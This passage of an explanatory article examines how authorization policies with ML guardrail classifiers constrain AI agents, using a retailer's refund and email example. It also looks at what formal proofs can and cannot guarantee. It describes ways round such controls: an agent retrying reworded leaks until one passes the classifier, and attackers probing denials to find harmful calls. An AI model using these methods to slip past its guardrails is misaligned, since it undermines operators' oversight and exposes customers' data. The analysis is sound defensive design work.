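| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

A retailer that tests the classifier on equal numbers of leaks and good emails would therefore expect one in ten alarms to be false, but in real traffic eleven in twelve would be. It should correct for how rare leaks are in its real traffic, or measure precision on a sample of that traffic.

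The score may also vary for the same input. Jinno sent the same violent sentence in Japanese four times, and the policy blocked it three times. He suggests that the score fluctuated around the default threshold of 0.2. Cedar's engine still makes the same decision for the same score, but this result suggests that its guarantee of the same decision for the same request may not extend to policies with guardrails. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often the decision changes.

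This makes retries more dangerous. If each reworded leak has an independent 10% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent that tries seven versions has a 52% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and a skilled attacker would probably need fewer tries. The retailer could limit the damage by blocking further emails in a session after one or two denials.

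Jinno describes a third kind of policy, `suppressOutput`, which checks a tool's reply after the tool has run and withholds it if it contains, for example, an email address. Withholding the reply to a refund call therefore doesn't reverse the refund.

### What a proof means with a classifier in the policy

Suppose a solver treats the score as an unknown number and shows that the policies never allow an email with a score above 0.5. The retailer wants to know that they never allow a leak:

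```
proved:    allows(P, x)    →  score(x) ≤ 0.5
wanted:    allows(P, x)    →  ¬leak(x)
missing:   score(x) ≤ 0.5  →  ¬leak(x)
```

The missing line is a claim about the classifier, and the solver has no formula for how the classifier scores text. In the email example, the claim is false for one leak in ten. The proof therefore shows that the policy follows the classifier's score, but not that the score is correct.

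Proofs about other attributes can still hold after a classifier is added. If the classifier is used in a forbid policy, it can only remove permissions, so a proven refund limit of $500 holds whatever the score is. Using it in a permit policy is riskier. If the retailer permitted refunds of up to $2,000 whenever a fraud classifier returned a low score, each mistake could cost up to $2,000, and the solver could prove only the $2,000 limit. It is therefore safer to use a classifier to narrow permissions that are already acceptable without it.

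Jinno's and AWS's sample commands for creating guardrail policies both use the `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` setting, so a retailer that copies them could deploy a policy with a logical error.

A guardrail can also fail to return a score. Jinno found that the service denied the call when it couldn't evaluate a policy. One policy that covered two model providers blocked every request to one of them, even harmless ones, until he wrote a separate policy for each provider.

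### A limit on the damage or false confidence?

AWS argues for a "safety envelope", a set of limits within which the agent can act freely. Such limits are valuable even though they don't identify harm. Suppose the refund service caps payouts at $5,000 a day across all customers. An attacker who completely controlled the model could take at most $5,000 a day through this tool. The retailer therefore knows the most it could lose this way each day and can decide whether it can afford that. The cap also works against new kinds of attack, which a classifier trained on known attacks may miss.

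This argument is strongest when the attribute measures the loss itself, as a refund amount does. It is much weaker for disclosures of information. A cap of 20 emails a day does little, because a single email can contain thousands of customer records. A limit of 2,000 characters per email is a real restriction, since it leaves room for perhaps 40 names and addresses. But it still allows a sentence about one customer's illness, and a character count doesn't measure how much that disclosure would harm her.

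Critics can object that a proof about such attributes makes a system look safer than it is. AWS invites this objection when it argues for Cedar by saying that organizations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended". Millstone and colleagues write that static checks "find bad rules, not organizational intent". AWS is more careful in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which states that validation doesn't confirm that a policy matches what its author meant, and leaves that judgment to the person responsible for the original document.

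Verifying a policy can increase harm if it gives a company false confidence and leads it to relax other safeguards. Suppose the retailer limits the agent to $100 refunds and has staff review a sample of them. After a solver verifies the policies, a manager raises the limit to $500 and ends the reviews. The proof is correct, but the greatest loss from a single refund is now about five times as large, and nobody is checking for fraud. Neither AWS nor Millstone and colleagues offer evidence on whether companies behave this way.

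Attackers also make averages misleading. The figure of ten leaks in 1,000 emails describes ordinary traffic. An attacker looks for harmful calls that have the same attributes as harmless ones, and every denial helps him find them. A policy that lets little harm through in a normal month may let through much more once someone has studied it. The safety-envelope argument doesn't depend on averages, so it still holds, but only for losses that the attributes limit.

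The retailer can reduce false confidence by reporting a measurement beside each proof. For example, it could state that the policies allow no refund of $500 or more through the gateway, then have staff investigate 200 randomly chosen refunds that the policies allowed. If staff found 6 undeserved refunds, the estimated rate of undeserved refunds would be 3%. If they found none, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level.
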